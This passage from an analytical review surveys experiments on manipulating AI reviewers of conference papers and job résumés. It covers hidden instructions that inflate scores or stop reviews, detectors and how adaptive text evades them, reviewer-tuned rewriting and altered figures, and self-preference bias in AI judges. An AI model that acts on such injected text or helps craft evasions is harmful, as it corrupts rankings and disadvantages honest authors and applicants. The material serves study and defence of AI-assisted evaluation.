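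A submitter usually doesn't know what prompt the reviewer will use. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, tested how much this matters by asking four researchers to write the prompt they would use for a conference review. The team then submitted 26 rejected ICLR papers to GPT-4o by hand through the ChatGPT interface, ten times for each combination of prompt and type of added text. The average score was already high, at 7.93. Adding text written as if the user preferred acceptance raised it to 9.79, and the average stayed between 9.66 and 9.92 across the four prompts. Keeping the prompt secret would therefore have given very little protection, at least for this model.

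Their evidence on other models is thinner, because usage limits restricted them to two papers. On those two, OpenAI's o3 went from 6.40 to 9.39, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 7.23 to 8.19 with the more effective of two texts. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 only with text meant to stop it from reviewing at all, which worked in all 40 trials. (Some authors might want this, to frustrate referees who use AI against the rules.)

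Collu and colleagues also tested five texts from real preprints on GPT-4o, again with two papers, and found no measurable effect. Zhou and colleagues took their fixed texts from the same collection, and one raised DeepSeek's average by 2.80 points. A text that fails on one model may work well on another.

Text optimized against one reviewing model raised other models' ratings by uneven amounts. Text that Zhou and colleagues tuned against GPT-5 raised DeepSeek's ratings by 2.72 points and Gemini's by about 2. Text tuned against DeepSeek raised GPT-5's ratings by only 0.15 points, and text tuned against Gemini raised them by 1.04. So hiding the identity of the reviewing model would help mainly when that model is harder to manipulate than the models submitters tune their text against.

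DeepSeek and Gemini also gave manipulated papers scores close to 10, however human referees had rated them. Papers that had started lower therefore gained more, which is especially harmful to a ranking because the scores then retained very little information about merit.

### Models released in 2026

The results above are best read as history, because GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and the first GPT-5 models are now old. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, several from 2026, on 898 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. They used a single overt command, disguised so that a human reader would see ordinary text in its place. Among papers that the model had rated below 8 without the command, they measured how many got a higher rating with it and how many reached 8.

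A model's resistance depended more on its developer than on its release date. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, raised its rating for 9.5% of these papers, and to 8 or above for 1.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as resistant, raising its rating for 9% to 13% of papers, depending on the conference. But Gemini 3 Flash raised its rating for 76%, and to 8 or above for 71%, which is no better than GPT-4o-mini from 2024 (68% and 67%). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest model in the study, did no better than Gemini 3 Flash.

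Even the low figures for GPT-5.4 may overstate the command's effect. A trivial change to a prompt can shift a rating up or down, and Li, Xiong and colleagues counted only the rises.

It is less clear how far this resistance extends, because the original GPT-5 already ignored this kind of overt command. Fake guidelines worked best on GPT-5, and the study didn't try them on GPT-5.4. Li, Xiong and colleagues found that wording made more difference on Gemini 3 Flash than the position of the text or the number of repetitions, so a low success rate for one text is weak evidence about others. Most of the models in the study were also their makers' smaller, cheaper versions, and a conference might well pay for a better one.

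### Safeguards around the model

An overseer can also change the system around the model. Zhou and colleagues first asked DeepSeek to look for manipulative text before scoring. It found the text in 99 of 100 papers, and the average rating fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the original 7.06. But 25 papers still scored more than 1.5 points above their own clean rating, and 17 scored more than 1.5 points below it. DeepSeek evidently did not always disregard the text it detected, and it sometimes overcompensated.

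Splitting the job worked better. A separate detector found the text, the software deleted it, and the reviewer saw only the cleaned paper. This setup caught 97% of cases and left three papers overrated and none underrated.

Zhou and colleagues then let the submitter adapt by asking a model to write text that would evade detection. The combined detector-and-reviewer caught only 24 of 100 papers, and 30 scored more than 1.5 points above their clean rating. The average rating was 8.11, well below the 10.00 that undisguised text got without a defence, so disguising the text made it less effective. They didn't report the same test for the two-step version, which a conference would want to use.

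Searching for suspicious words is easier to evade. Collu and colleagues disguised the key words in a text designed to leave a detectable trace in the review, and its success rate on GPT-4o fell only from 93% to 79%. Reading pages as images should remove white text, which is invisible on the page, but attackers can still alter the figures. Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, worked with 1,136 papers from ICLR and the publishing platform F1000Research, and altered figures too slightly for people to notice. These changes raised the sum of eight ratings, each out of 10, by up to 14 points. A commercial reviewer's weights are private, so an attacker would have to develop the changes on an open model and rely on them also working on the commercial one.

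*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested four complete reviewing systems, built on older models, on 50 rejected papers. The average score from the system based on Claude Sonnet 4 rose only from 6.44 to 6.70, but the change varied widely between papers, with a standard deviation of 1.85 points. The system detected the inserted text in 8 of the 50 papers and treated most of those cases as serious ethical violations, but the text strongly influenced many of its other reviews. It received each paper as both text and images, which probably helped it detect words that weren't visible on the page.

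The experiments don't account for the consequences of getting caught. For an author, a one-in-six chance of exposure could outweigh a higher score, particularly as ICLR now classes hidden instructions as research misconduct. The experiments also test only the AI's output, so they don't show whether a manipulated review would change an editor's or committee's decision. The AI reviews at AAAI contained no score, so an inflated rating would not have reached the committee. The wording of the review could still have influenced the committee, but Zhu and colleagues found that the general command left the topics of praise and criticism almost unchanged. Text that removed all but one weakness from the review would have changed what the committee read.

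### Ten résumés for one job

In experiments on papers, researchers manipulate one submission at a time, but job applicants compete directly. Baxi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 rank pools of ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job requiring at least five years' experience. Some résumés included an extra sentence that added no qualifications. The descriptive version was praise for the candidate as exceptionally well qualified, and the instructive version was a command to rank the candidate above all others.

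In the equal pools, all ten candidates had five years' experience. In the unequal pools, five had ten years and five had five. All the résumés used the same template. Baxi and colleagues shuffled the order of the résumés in each round and ran 100 rounds of each single-manipulator test. The table shows the average number of places the candidate gained, with the share of rounds in which the candidate moved up in brackets.

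| Model and type of text | Among equals | Stronger candidate, unequal pool | Weaker candidate, unequal pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, descriptive | 4.2 (86%) | 1.5 (59%) | 3.0 (41%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, instructive | 4.1 (85%) | 2.0 (79%) | 6.5 (93%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, descriptive | 0.6 (7%) | 0.1 (14%) | 0.0 (7%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructive | 2.4 (60%) | 1.0 (49%) | 2.6 (46%) |

Among equally qualified candidates, the average starting rank is 5.5, so a gain of 4.2 places puts the manipulator between first and second on average. The employer still gets an equally good candidate, but the honest applicants who move down are worse off.

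The results from the unequal pools are more worrying. With the instructive text, DeepSeek ranked weaker candidates above stronger ones more often than Baxi and colleagues' word "occasionally" suggests. If a model ranks all five stronger candidates first, the weaker ones average eighth place. A gain of 6.5 places moves a weaker candidate to about 1.5, ahead of nearly all the stronger candidates nearly every time. The stronger candidates gained less, mainly because they had less room to rise.

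With the descriptive text, DeepSeek moved the weaker candidate up in only 41% of rounds. The average gain was 3.0 places, so the successful rounds must have moved the candidate up about seven places, past most of the stronger candidates. The descriptive text had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini, but the instructive text moved the weaker candidate up in nearly half the rounds, by almost six places on average when it worked. The five-year gap in experience therefore didn't reliably stop a weaker candidate from passing stronger ones when the model responded to the type of text used. All the candidates met the job's minimum requirement, so the experiment doesn't show whether an unqualified applicant could do the same.

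Baxi and colleagues then let several candidates manipulate their résumés at once, with 30 rounds per test. In the equal pools, candidates' average gains with DeepSeek shrank steadily as more résumés included the text, and the share of candidates moving up approached zero once about 80% of résumés included it. With GPT-4o-mini, gains declined in the same way for the instructive text and were small throughout for the descriptive text.

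Most of this saturation is arithmetic, since only one candidate can be first. Suppose k of ten equal candidates add the text and the model puts all of them ahead of the rest. Their average rank is then (k + 1)/2 instead of 5.5, so the average gain is

(10 − k)/2 places.

That is 4.5 places for a lone manipulator, 2.5 when five candidates do it, 1 when eight do and 0 when everyone does. DeepSeek's success rate fell somewhat faster than this alone would explain, so the text probably also had less effect on the model once most résumés contained it.

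Anyone who abstains still loses, because the ranks always add up to the same total. If nine candidates each gain 0.2 places, the tenth drops 1.8. In the unequal pools, where Baxi and colleagues let only one group manipulate at a time, the gains again declined as more of the group joined in. The largest gains came when only one or two weaker candidates used the instructive text.

Baxi and colleagues didn't model shortlists, interviews or checks by a recruiter. Suppose an employer interviews the top three candidates, and DeepSeek has ranked a weaker one first. The interviewer may well correct the mistake, since the résumés show that this person has five years' experience and the other two have ten. But the candidate who would have been third is now fourth and doesn't get an interview.

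## Experiments: visible rewriting that leaves the evidence unchanged

Rewriting that changes only a paper's presentation is much harder to ban than hidden instructions. In 2026, several research groups had language models revise papers this way and compared AI reviewers' scores before and after. Average gains ranged from about a quarter of a point to a point and a half on a ten-point scale, and were largest when a model rewrote most of the paper over several rounds of feedback.

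Two earlier papers set the pattern for these experiments. Kaneko's *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) searched for paraphrases of the abstract that raised the score, using more than two thousand model calls per paper. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), Baumann, Pei and colleagues had a model rewrite the whole paper in response to an AI review, which they called "paper laundering". Hatzel, Steindl and Strich point out in *Review Arcade* (2026) that the prompt did not strictly limit the model to cosmetic edits. Some of the gain may therefore have come from changes of substance.

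Hatzel and colleagues ran a similar experiment on submissions to ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for computational linguistics. They revised papers over ten rounds of AI feedback and, as a control, had the AI review the unedited papers ten times. Scores rose significantly for up to 35% of papers. The settings ranged from cosmetic edits to fabrication, so cosmetic edits alone raised scores significantly for at most 35% of papers.

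### Rewriting only the abstract

Li and colleagues at Oxford changed only the abstract, which makes up about 3.5% of a conference paper's text. They used 100 papers: 40 rejected by ICLR 2025, 40 AI-written papers rejected by the Agents4Science conference, and 20 from the journal *Nature Communications*. Their main figures cover only the 80 rejected papers, whose authors would have the most reason to try this.

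They compared three styles of rewriting:

- Meaning-preserving rewriting changes the words and sentence structure but none of the claims. The model that does the rewriting also checks that the meaning is the same.
- Summary-based rewriting produces a new abstract from a summary of the whole paper, so it can choose different points to emphasise.
- Overclaiming presents the contribution as more important. The prompt is milder than the name, since it forbids invented results and tells the model to avoid exaggeration.

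For each style, the search ran for five rounds. In each round the model usually wrote four new abstracts, and the AI reviewer reviewed the paper six times with each one. The abstract with the best average rating became the starting point for the next round if it beat the current one. This took about five minutes and $1 per paper. Li and colleagues then compared eight reviews of the original with eight of the final version.

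They counted successes in two ways. The looser criterion required only that the average of the eight ratings go up. The stricter one also required the rise to be statistically significant, based on a test of whether one set of ratings tends to be higher than another. When only the best of the three styles was counted for each paper, over 60% of papers met the looser criterion and about 38% met the stricter one.

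The 60% figure is very weak evidence. If rewriting had no effect, the original would have the highest of the four averages only a quarter of the time. At least one of the three rewrites would therefore beat the original by luck for up to 75% of papers (fewer, allowing for ties), if the final reviews decide which style counts as best. The 38% figure is much stronger evidence. Each significance test has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so three attempts would produce a success by luck for at most 15% of papers.

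Among the papers that met the stricter criterion, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. These averages leave out every paper on which the rewriting failed. If the other papers' scores didn't change on average, the mean gain over all 80 was about 0.5 points with Gemini and about 0.3 with GPT.

Weaker papers gained more. When the AI reviewer had rated the original below 4, rewriting it in the best style met the stricter criterion more than half the time and raised the score by at least 1.25 points on average. For papers rated between 4 and 7, it succeeded less than 30% of the time and raised the score by about 0.75. Part of this difference may be luck, because a paper with unusually harsh first reviews will tend to score higher the next time even if nobody edits it. If most of the difference is real, it is the same harmful pattern that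 hidden instructions produced with DeepSeek and Gemini.

The results for *Nature Communications* were weaker. Summary-based rewriting met the stricter criterion for four of the 20 papers with Gemini. With GPT 5.4 Mini it did so for only one, which is the number expected by chance. Li and colleagues suggest that the abstract had less influence because these papers were longer, so it made up only about 1.5% of the text.

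A bigger budget may help. Li and colleagues spent about 17 times as much on one paper for which the ordinary search with Gemini had failed, and gained roughly another point. It's hard to say from one paper how often this would work.

### Choosing the luckiest draft

Suppose an author has 20 equally good drafts and gets one AI review of each. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. A fresh review of that draft would, on average, remove this apparent gain.

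How much this matters depends on how much the reviewer's ratings vary. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared pairs of AI reviews of the same papers. The two ratings differed by an average of 0.12 points for the steadiest language model and 0.81 for the least steady. If the variation is roughly normal, the standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.7. The best of 20 equally good drafts would score 0.2 points above their average by chance with the steadiest model and 1.3 points above it with the least steady. The 1.3-point gain is as large as the one Li and colleagues found with Gemini. Averaging six reviews per draft, as they did during the search, would reduce it to about 0.5. The separate set of eight reviews at the end should remove the rest.

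Some newer models are fairly repeatable. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study, led by Zongrui Yang, in which models reviewed 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. Despite the headline, this is the share of papers whose scores did not drift. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for just over 30%.

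Even a model that gave its usual score on 94.5% of runs would give ten identical scores for only about 57% of papers. Voss adds that all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. So for most papers, an author who picked the best of ten equally good drafts could gain at most a point by luck.

Repeatable reviews don't protect against tuning. A reviewer with no randomness could still prefer one wording every time, and an author would need only one review per draft to discover that preference. In Li and colleagues' experiment, ratings also became more consistent after meaning-preserving and summary-based rewriting. An editor who requested several AI reviews to guard against a fluke would therefore have found more agreement on the inflated rating.

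### Rewriting everything except the evidence

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) let a model change most of a paper. They divided the paper's source file into three zones. In the free zone (abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion), the model could rewrite anything as long as it added no unsupported scientific claims. In the limited zone (descriptions of methods and analysis of results), it could rephrase and reorganise but had to keep the facts. It could not change the fixed zone, which contained the data, tables, figures, equations, proofs and numerical results.

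Yang and colleagues selected over 500 unpublished preprints on machine learning and related fields that had middling AI scores. Each campaign began with three AI reviews of the original paper. A model picked out recurring praise and complaints, used them to choose from more than 20 editing strategies, and revised the paper. The AI reviewer then reviewed the new version three times, and a separate step compared the old and new reviews. The process kept a revision only if the praise had grown, the criticism had not become much harsher, and a combined score, based mostly on the rating, was the highest so far. It ran for up to eight rounds.

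| AI reviewer | Rating before | Rating after | Average gain | Papers gaining at least 1 point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 1.47 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 0.91 | 58.4% |

Across the three models, the average gain was 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

Yang and colleagues don't state that the final ratings came from fresh reviews, so the winning versions may have benefited from luck. The effect can't have been large, because even for the least consistent of the three models, reviews of the same paper had a standard deviation of only 0.28 points. An average of three reviews would have a standard deviation of 0.16, and the top-rated of eight equally good versions would look only about 0.2 points better than it was.

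The rating scale may account for more of the difference between models. ICLR's form offers ratings of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a paper gains two points by moving up one step from 3 but only one point by moving up one step from 5. Sonnet 4's average rating started between 3 and 5, where a step is worth more, and GPT-5-mini's started just above 5.

On a smaller set of papers, Yang and colleagues compared their method with the two earlier ones and with an agent that repeatedly revised the whole paper without adapting its strategies to the reviews.

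| Method | Average gain, Sonnet 4 | Average gain, Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rewrite of the whole paper (after Baumann and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract (after Kaneko) | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Repeated revision with fixed strategies | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 1.53 | 1.02 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier methods. Yang and colleagues cut Kaneko's search from 32 steps with eight candidates each to eight rounds with three, and ran Baumann and colleagues' method as a single rewrite, although Hatzel and colleagues describe it as iterative. Still, the abstract-only gains of 0.3 to 0.5 points are close to the rough averages for Li and colleagues' 80 papers, so two groups using different papers and models seem to agree on how much rewriting the abstract alone can raise scores.

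### Why 75% and 38% aren't comparable

The headline rates don't show that Yang and colleagues' method is twice as effective as Li and colleagues', because the two studies define success differently. Li and colleagues require a statistically significant rise in the average rating, while Yang and colleagues require a rise of at least one point. Suppose a paper gets a 5 in all eight reviews before rewriting, and four 5s and four 6s afterwards. The half-point rise is statistically significant, so Li and colleagues would count a success and Yang and colleagues a failure. A paper with widely scattered ratings could gain a full point without the rise being significant, and would then be a success only by Yang and colleagues' definition.

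The average gains are not comparable either, because Yang and colleagues averaged over all their papers, while Li and colleagues averaged only over their successes. Li and colleagues' 38% is also based on the best of three styles, and their reviewers were different models that read extracted text instead of PDFs. The comparison on shared papers in the table above is much more informative.

### Praise, criticism and polish

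Yang and colleagues also tracked how the text of the reviews changed in every round, including rounds whose revisions they discarded. Praise became stronger in 86.1% of rounds and weaker in 12.4%. Criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in 31.6%. In nearly a fifth of rounds, praise became stronger and criticism became harsher. Even among the rounds that raised the score, criticism became harsher in 15.8%.

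A likely reason is that rewriting can add praise to a paper but can't add missing experiments. If the introduction calls a method the first of its kind, the reviewer may repeat that, and Yang and colleagues found reviews that reused the paper's own phrases. But if the reviewer complains that there are too few datasets, rewriting can't add more, and a paragraph defending the choice may draw attention to the gap. Rewriting did improve the scores of papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, but they levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, just short of ICLR's acceptance threshold.

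Changes to a paper's framing also did better than changes to its prose. Overall, 30.8% of rounds produced a version that survived. The rate was 49.3% for rounds that rewrote the related-work section to stress what was new, and 44.9% for rounds that expanded the discussion of existing results. It was 27.8% for rounds that included local polishing and 26.5% for rounds that put the method into a formal algorithm box. This makes sense if the overall rating depends mostly on how new and important the work seems, because a comparison with earlier papers gives the reviewer an argument for novelty that smoother sentences don't provide.

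These figures don't isolate the effect of each strategy, because the model chose strategies in response to the reviews and often used several at once. The division between framing and polish is also less clear than Yang and colleagues suggest. They class removing self-deprecating words such as "modest" and "preliminary" as a surface edit, but it had a survival rate of 40.0%, higher than the 37.4% for reframing the abstract. Sounding confident may therefore matter as much as reorganising the argument.

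### Gains with other reviewers

To test transfer, Yang and colleagues took papers tuned against one model and had the others review them.

| Tuned against | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 | Gain with GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.27 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.93 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

The average gain was 1.42 points when the tuning and reviewing models matched and 0.88 when they didn't, so about 60% of the gain carried over to other models. The amount varied widely between models. Papers tuned against GPT-5-mini gained almost nothing with Sonnet 4.5, while papers tuned against Sonnet 4.5 gained more with Sonnet 4 than with Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4's scores seem to be easier to raise in general. Papers tuned under ICLR's guidelines also gained 0.60 points under NeurIPS's guidelines and 0.53 under ICML's, both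 on a six-point scale.

Li and colleagues tested whether the optimized abstracts transferred to the larger models GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, between the two companies' models, and to reviewing prompts with more or less guidance. Success rates generally fell, but the gains among successes stayed about the same size. The similar size is partly to be expected, because only fairly large gains can pass a significance test with eight reviews. They did not optimize the abstracts to work on several models at once, which would probably have made transfer easier.

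The transfer may occur partly because AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, compared panels of up to eight models from different families with human reviewers on 1,404 conference submissions. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. These were ordinary submissions, so the result doesn't show that tuned papers would fool a whole panel. But if models overrate the same papers, an author has a better chance of finding wording that several of them overrate.

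Switching to a newer model version could also raise or lower the gains. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of how AI reviews change between versions, argues against treating their scores as stable measures of quality. The two main rewriting experiments used mostly small or older models as reviewers, and neither tested one as recent as Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote King and Worthington's AI reviews.

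### Does clearer writing deserve a higher score?

An objection to all these experiments is that authors may deserve some of the gain, since reviewers are supposed to reward good writing and ICLR's review form includes a score for presentation.

The objection is strongest against Li and colleagues' most successful style, summary-based rewriting. Its prompt contains much the same advice a good supervisor would give a student: improve clarity, coherence and precision, state the contribution concretely, and avoid hype and unsupported claims.

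Li and colleagues reply that the new abstracts were, if anything, slightly less fluent. But they measured fluency by how predictable the text was to GPT-2 XL, an old language model, and predictability is not the same as clarity. Replacing a vague phrase with a specific result makes an abstract less predictable but more useful. Their better evidence is that the marks for soundness and contribution rose more than the mark for presentation. A new abstract can't make an experiment sounder, although it might help a reviewer understand why the experiment was sound.

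*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of good prose and confident prose separately. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 papers from ICLR 2026 to produce two pairs of versions. One pair differed in the range of vocabulary and phrasing, to match typical differences between native and non-native academic English. The other differed in how confidently the text presented the same findings. All versions were grammatical, and the rewriting didn't involve a search for high scores, so selection from noise isn't a concern. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, reviewed the versions.

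Confidence strongly and consistently affected the reviews, while language proficiency had a much smaller effect that varied between models. If AI reviewers were mainly rewarding good prose, proficiency should have mattered more.

The comparison between the confident and cautious versions doesn't quite show that confident wording helps, because most of the contrast came from making papers unusually timid. The original papers had 1.5 hedging expressions (words such as "may" and "appears") per thousand words. The confident versions had 0.8, while the cautious ones had 13.6, about nine times as many as the originals. The reviewers may have been marking down timidity more than rewarding confidence, and a human reader might also wonder why the authors seemed so unsure of their results.

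In their case study, Yang and colleagues raised Sonnet 4.5's rating of one paper from 3 to 6, and the changes in the review seem only partly justified. The original review listed the use of only two datasets as a weakness. The revision described the same two as "complementary data regimes", and the new review listed this as a strength, while keeping a milder version of the criticism. It's hard to see why better explanation would justify that much of a change. The original review also listed the lack of computational complexity analysis as a weakness. The revision added one to the discussion, and the new review dropped the criticism because the paper had at least partly addressed it. The revision also added a formal proposition and proof restating a known result, which seems to stretch the rule that equations and proofs stay fixed.

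Neither study had experts rate both versions without knowing which was which, which would have been the direct way to settle the matter. Li and colleagues used no human raters. Yang and colleagues had three people compare 30 pairs of papers blind, but asked them only whether the scientific content was the same. Only 20 of the 30 pairs met the threshold for preserved content. On a scale from 0 to 2, agreement was high for the experimental setup (1.93) and the methods (1.87), but the score for conclusions and main claims was 0.97, which corresponds to "partially different". Some of the revisions apparently changed the papers' main claims, which are part of their content, though Yang and colleagues treat this as a difference of narrative framing.

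Both studies show that the AI's score f can rise a lot while the experiments stay the same. Neither measured merit V, so neither establishes that the change in merit stayed within the tolerance ε. Yang and colleagues' revised papers gained 1.21 points, of which only about 0.7 was undeserved if experts would have given them half a point more for better explanation, whereas the undeserved part was about 1.7 if experts would have taken off half a point for inflated conclusions. How much of the gain was deserved is unknown, but it seems unlikely that all of it was, since polishing helped so little and confidence mattered more than proficiency.

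The effect on editors is also unmeasured. Li and colleagues warn that inflated AI reviews could shift some editorial recommendations from rejection towards acceptance, but they report no experiment with editors. This is plausible, especially for revisions like the one in Yang and colleagues' case study, where three of the reviewer's six original complaints disappeared. A committee like AAAI's would have read the friendlier AI review alongside human reviews of the same rewritten paper. Whether the human reviews would also have been friendlier depends on V, which has not been measured.

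## Experiments: AI reviewers that favour text from particular models

The rewriting experiments involved deliberate tuning, but a submitter can also gain an advantage without trying to. If an AI reviewer favours its own writing, an applicant who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a résumé will do better with every employer who screens with the same model, even without knowing which one they use.

Researchers say a model shows self-preference when it rates its own text above equally good text from other sources. The main difficulty in testing for this is establishing that the other text is equally good. Otherwise, the model might choose its own text because it writes well and judges well.

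### Résumés with a new summary

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 résumés that job seekers wrote before language models were in wide use. Each of nine models read a résumé without its executive summary, the short paragraph at the top, and wrote a new one. The same model then compared the human summary with its own, shown in random order and without the rest of the résumé, and chose the stronger candidate.

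The study tried to hold quality constant in two ways. It used a regression to adjust for differences in length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. It also had 18 people each judge 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who or what had written them.

After the regression adjustment, the larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. These figures are differences between two probabilities, so GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human-written one about 9%. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had no self-preference. The three models in the human comparison (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) chose their own summaries even when people thought the human-written one was better.

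The regression probably doesn't hold quality constant, because it captures the summaries' content only roughly. In one of the paper's examples, the human summary mentions a friendly attitude and skill with network problems. GPT-4-turbo's version adds a degree, a second language and top customer-satisfaction ratings, all from elsewhere in the résumé. A judge that sees only the summaries has a good reason to choose GPT-4-turbo's.

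A follow-up experiment dealt with this by having the models polish the human summary, with instructions not to add or remove any information. Self-preference fell, but it was still large. The table shows this result along with two remedies that Xu and colleagues tested on the original task. (The figures for polished summaries come from applying their formula to their regression coefficients.)

| Judge | New summary | Polished human summary | New summary, judge told to ignore authorship | New summary, vote of three models |
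| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 49% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 69% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 64% | 60% | 29% |

Telling the judge to ignore whether a human or an AI wrote the text helped a lot only with Llama. Having the original judge vote with two small Llama models worked better, but this may be because the small models chose almost at random, as the regression explained very little of their choices. Two random voters would halve any preference of the main judge, which would take GPT-4o from 82% to 41%. They would also halve its preference for better candidates.

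### Simulated hiring

Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations, with 30 rounds for each. In every round, five candidates appeared twice, once with their human summary and once with the judge's own version, and the judge picked four of the ten for interview. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting and narrowest in fields such as agriculture. If these figures are ratios, the AI versions took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places instead of 2. (The paper sometimes uses "more likely" for a difference in percentage points, which would make the effect larger.)

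The paper describes the winners as candidates who used the same model as the employer. But no candidate in the simulation used a different model, so the simulation shows an advantage for AI writing over human writing and can't show whether matching the employer's model matters.

The paper's direct comparisons between AI writers suggest that matching the reviewer's model matters much less. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, by 12 to 16 percentage points after adjustment. But Llama showed little preference either way, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, so an applicant facing GPT-4o would apparently have done better to write with DeepSeek. With human judgements as the benchmark, none of the three models had a statistically significant self-preference, but this was a weak test because each comparison had only three annotators.

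### Cover letters from eleven models

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, studied a market where every applicant uses AI. For each of ten jobs, eleven models each wrote cover letters for 50 candidates. Nine were commercially hosted, and two were small enough to run on a laptop. The nine hosted models then scored every candidate from 1 to 10, both from the letter alone and from the letter with the CV.

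The judges mostly agreed on how to rank the writers. When they saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average, those by GPT-4o-mini 0.44 above, and those by Llama 3.1 8B 0.53 below. On average, two judges' rankings of the eleven letters for the same candidate had a correlation of 0.63. Adding the CV reduced this to 0.27 and shrank the largest advantage to 0.12 points, because the judges then relied mostly on the CV. The two laptop models still ranked lowest.

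Some judges showed self-preference on top of the shared ranking. With the CV present, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated its own letters 0.22 points above its average, GPT-5-mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. But the nine judges as a group also rated these models' letters above average, by 0.10, 0.12 and 0.12 points. Subtracting that leaves 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02 points that might be due to self-preference, which is very little on a ten-point scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no self-preference.

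The choice of writer also affected some judges' rankings more than others. When judges saw only the letters, the effect was largest for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which ranked its own letters and those of Gemini 3 Flash about two places above the middle. When judges also saw the CV, the effect was smallest for Gemini 3.5 Flash and largest for DeepSeek V3.2, but DeepSeek V3.2 favoured letters by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini the most.

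To estimate the effect on shortlists, Pagan and colleagues had each judge rank the candidates by CV alone and labelled the top 25 strong. They gave all the strong candidates letters from one model and all the weaker ones letters from another, then counted how many strong candidates dropped out of the top 25. When all the letters came from the same model, about 8% of the strong candidates dropped out, or two in 25. In the worst pairing, where the strong candidates used Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, another 7.3% dropped out, or 1.8 in 25. With the most affected judge, the worst figure was 3.2 in 25.

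Pagan and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because applicants who use no AI probably do worse. That may be true, but 1.8 is close to a worst case for a market where everyone uses AI. Strong candidates wouldn't all choose the weakest writing model, and people who can't pay for AI may well use a free chatbot instead of running a small model on a laptop. In head-to-head comparisons that excluded self-judging, the hosted models' average win rates were between 47% and 56%, so the choice among them made little difference.

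The shared ranking seems to come from measurable features of style. When the judges saw only the letter, all nine rewarded language close to the job advertisement far more than any other feature, and GPT-4o-mini's letters echoed the advertisement the most. A set of such features predicted scores about as well as the writer's identity did, which Pagan and colleagues take as evidence against a hidden "writer fingerprint". Because that check pooled all nine judges, it is good evidence about the shared ranking but wouldn't detect a judge responding to something particular in its own text.

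### What labels do

Being told who wrote a text might also affect a judge's verdict. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write ten blog posts and then judge all 30 with true, false or no author labels. The label "Claude" generally raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post. Claude picked its own posts as best 47% of the time without labels, 60% with true labels, and 18% when they were labelled as Gemini's. Gemini's votes for its own posts fell from 45% without labels to 11% with true labels, the opposite of self-preference. These shifts are large, though the study covered only ten topics.

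*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided model names and removed writing style. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, picked sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and one another's sets on a seven-point scale. Without labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best. After adjusting for quality and each judge's strictness, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points across all ten judges, and 0.003 when they excluded two that barely distinguished between sets. Judges varied a lot, so some may still favour themselves.

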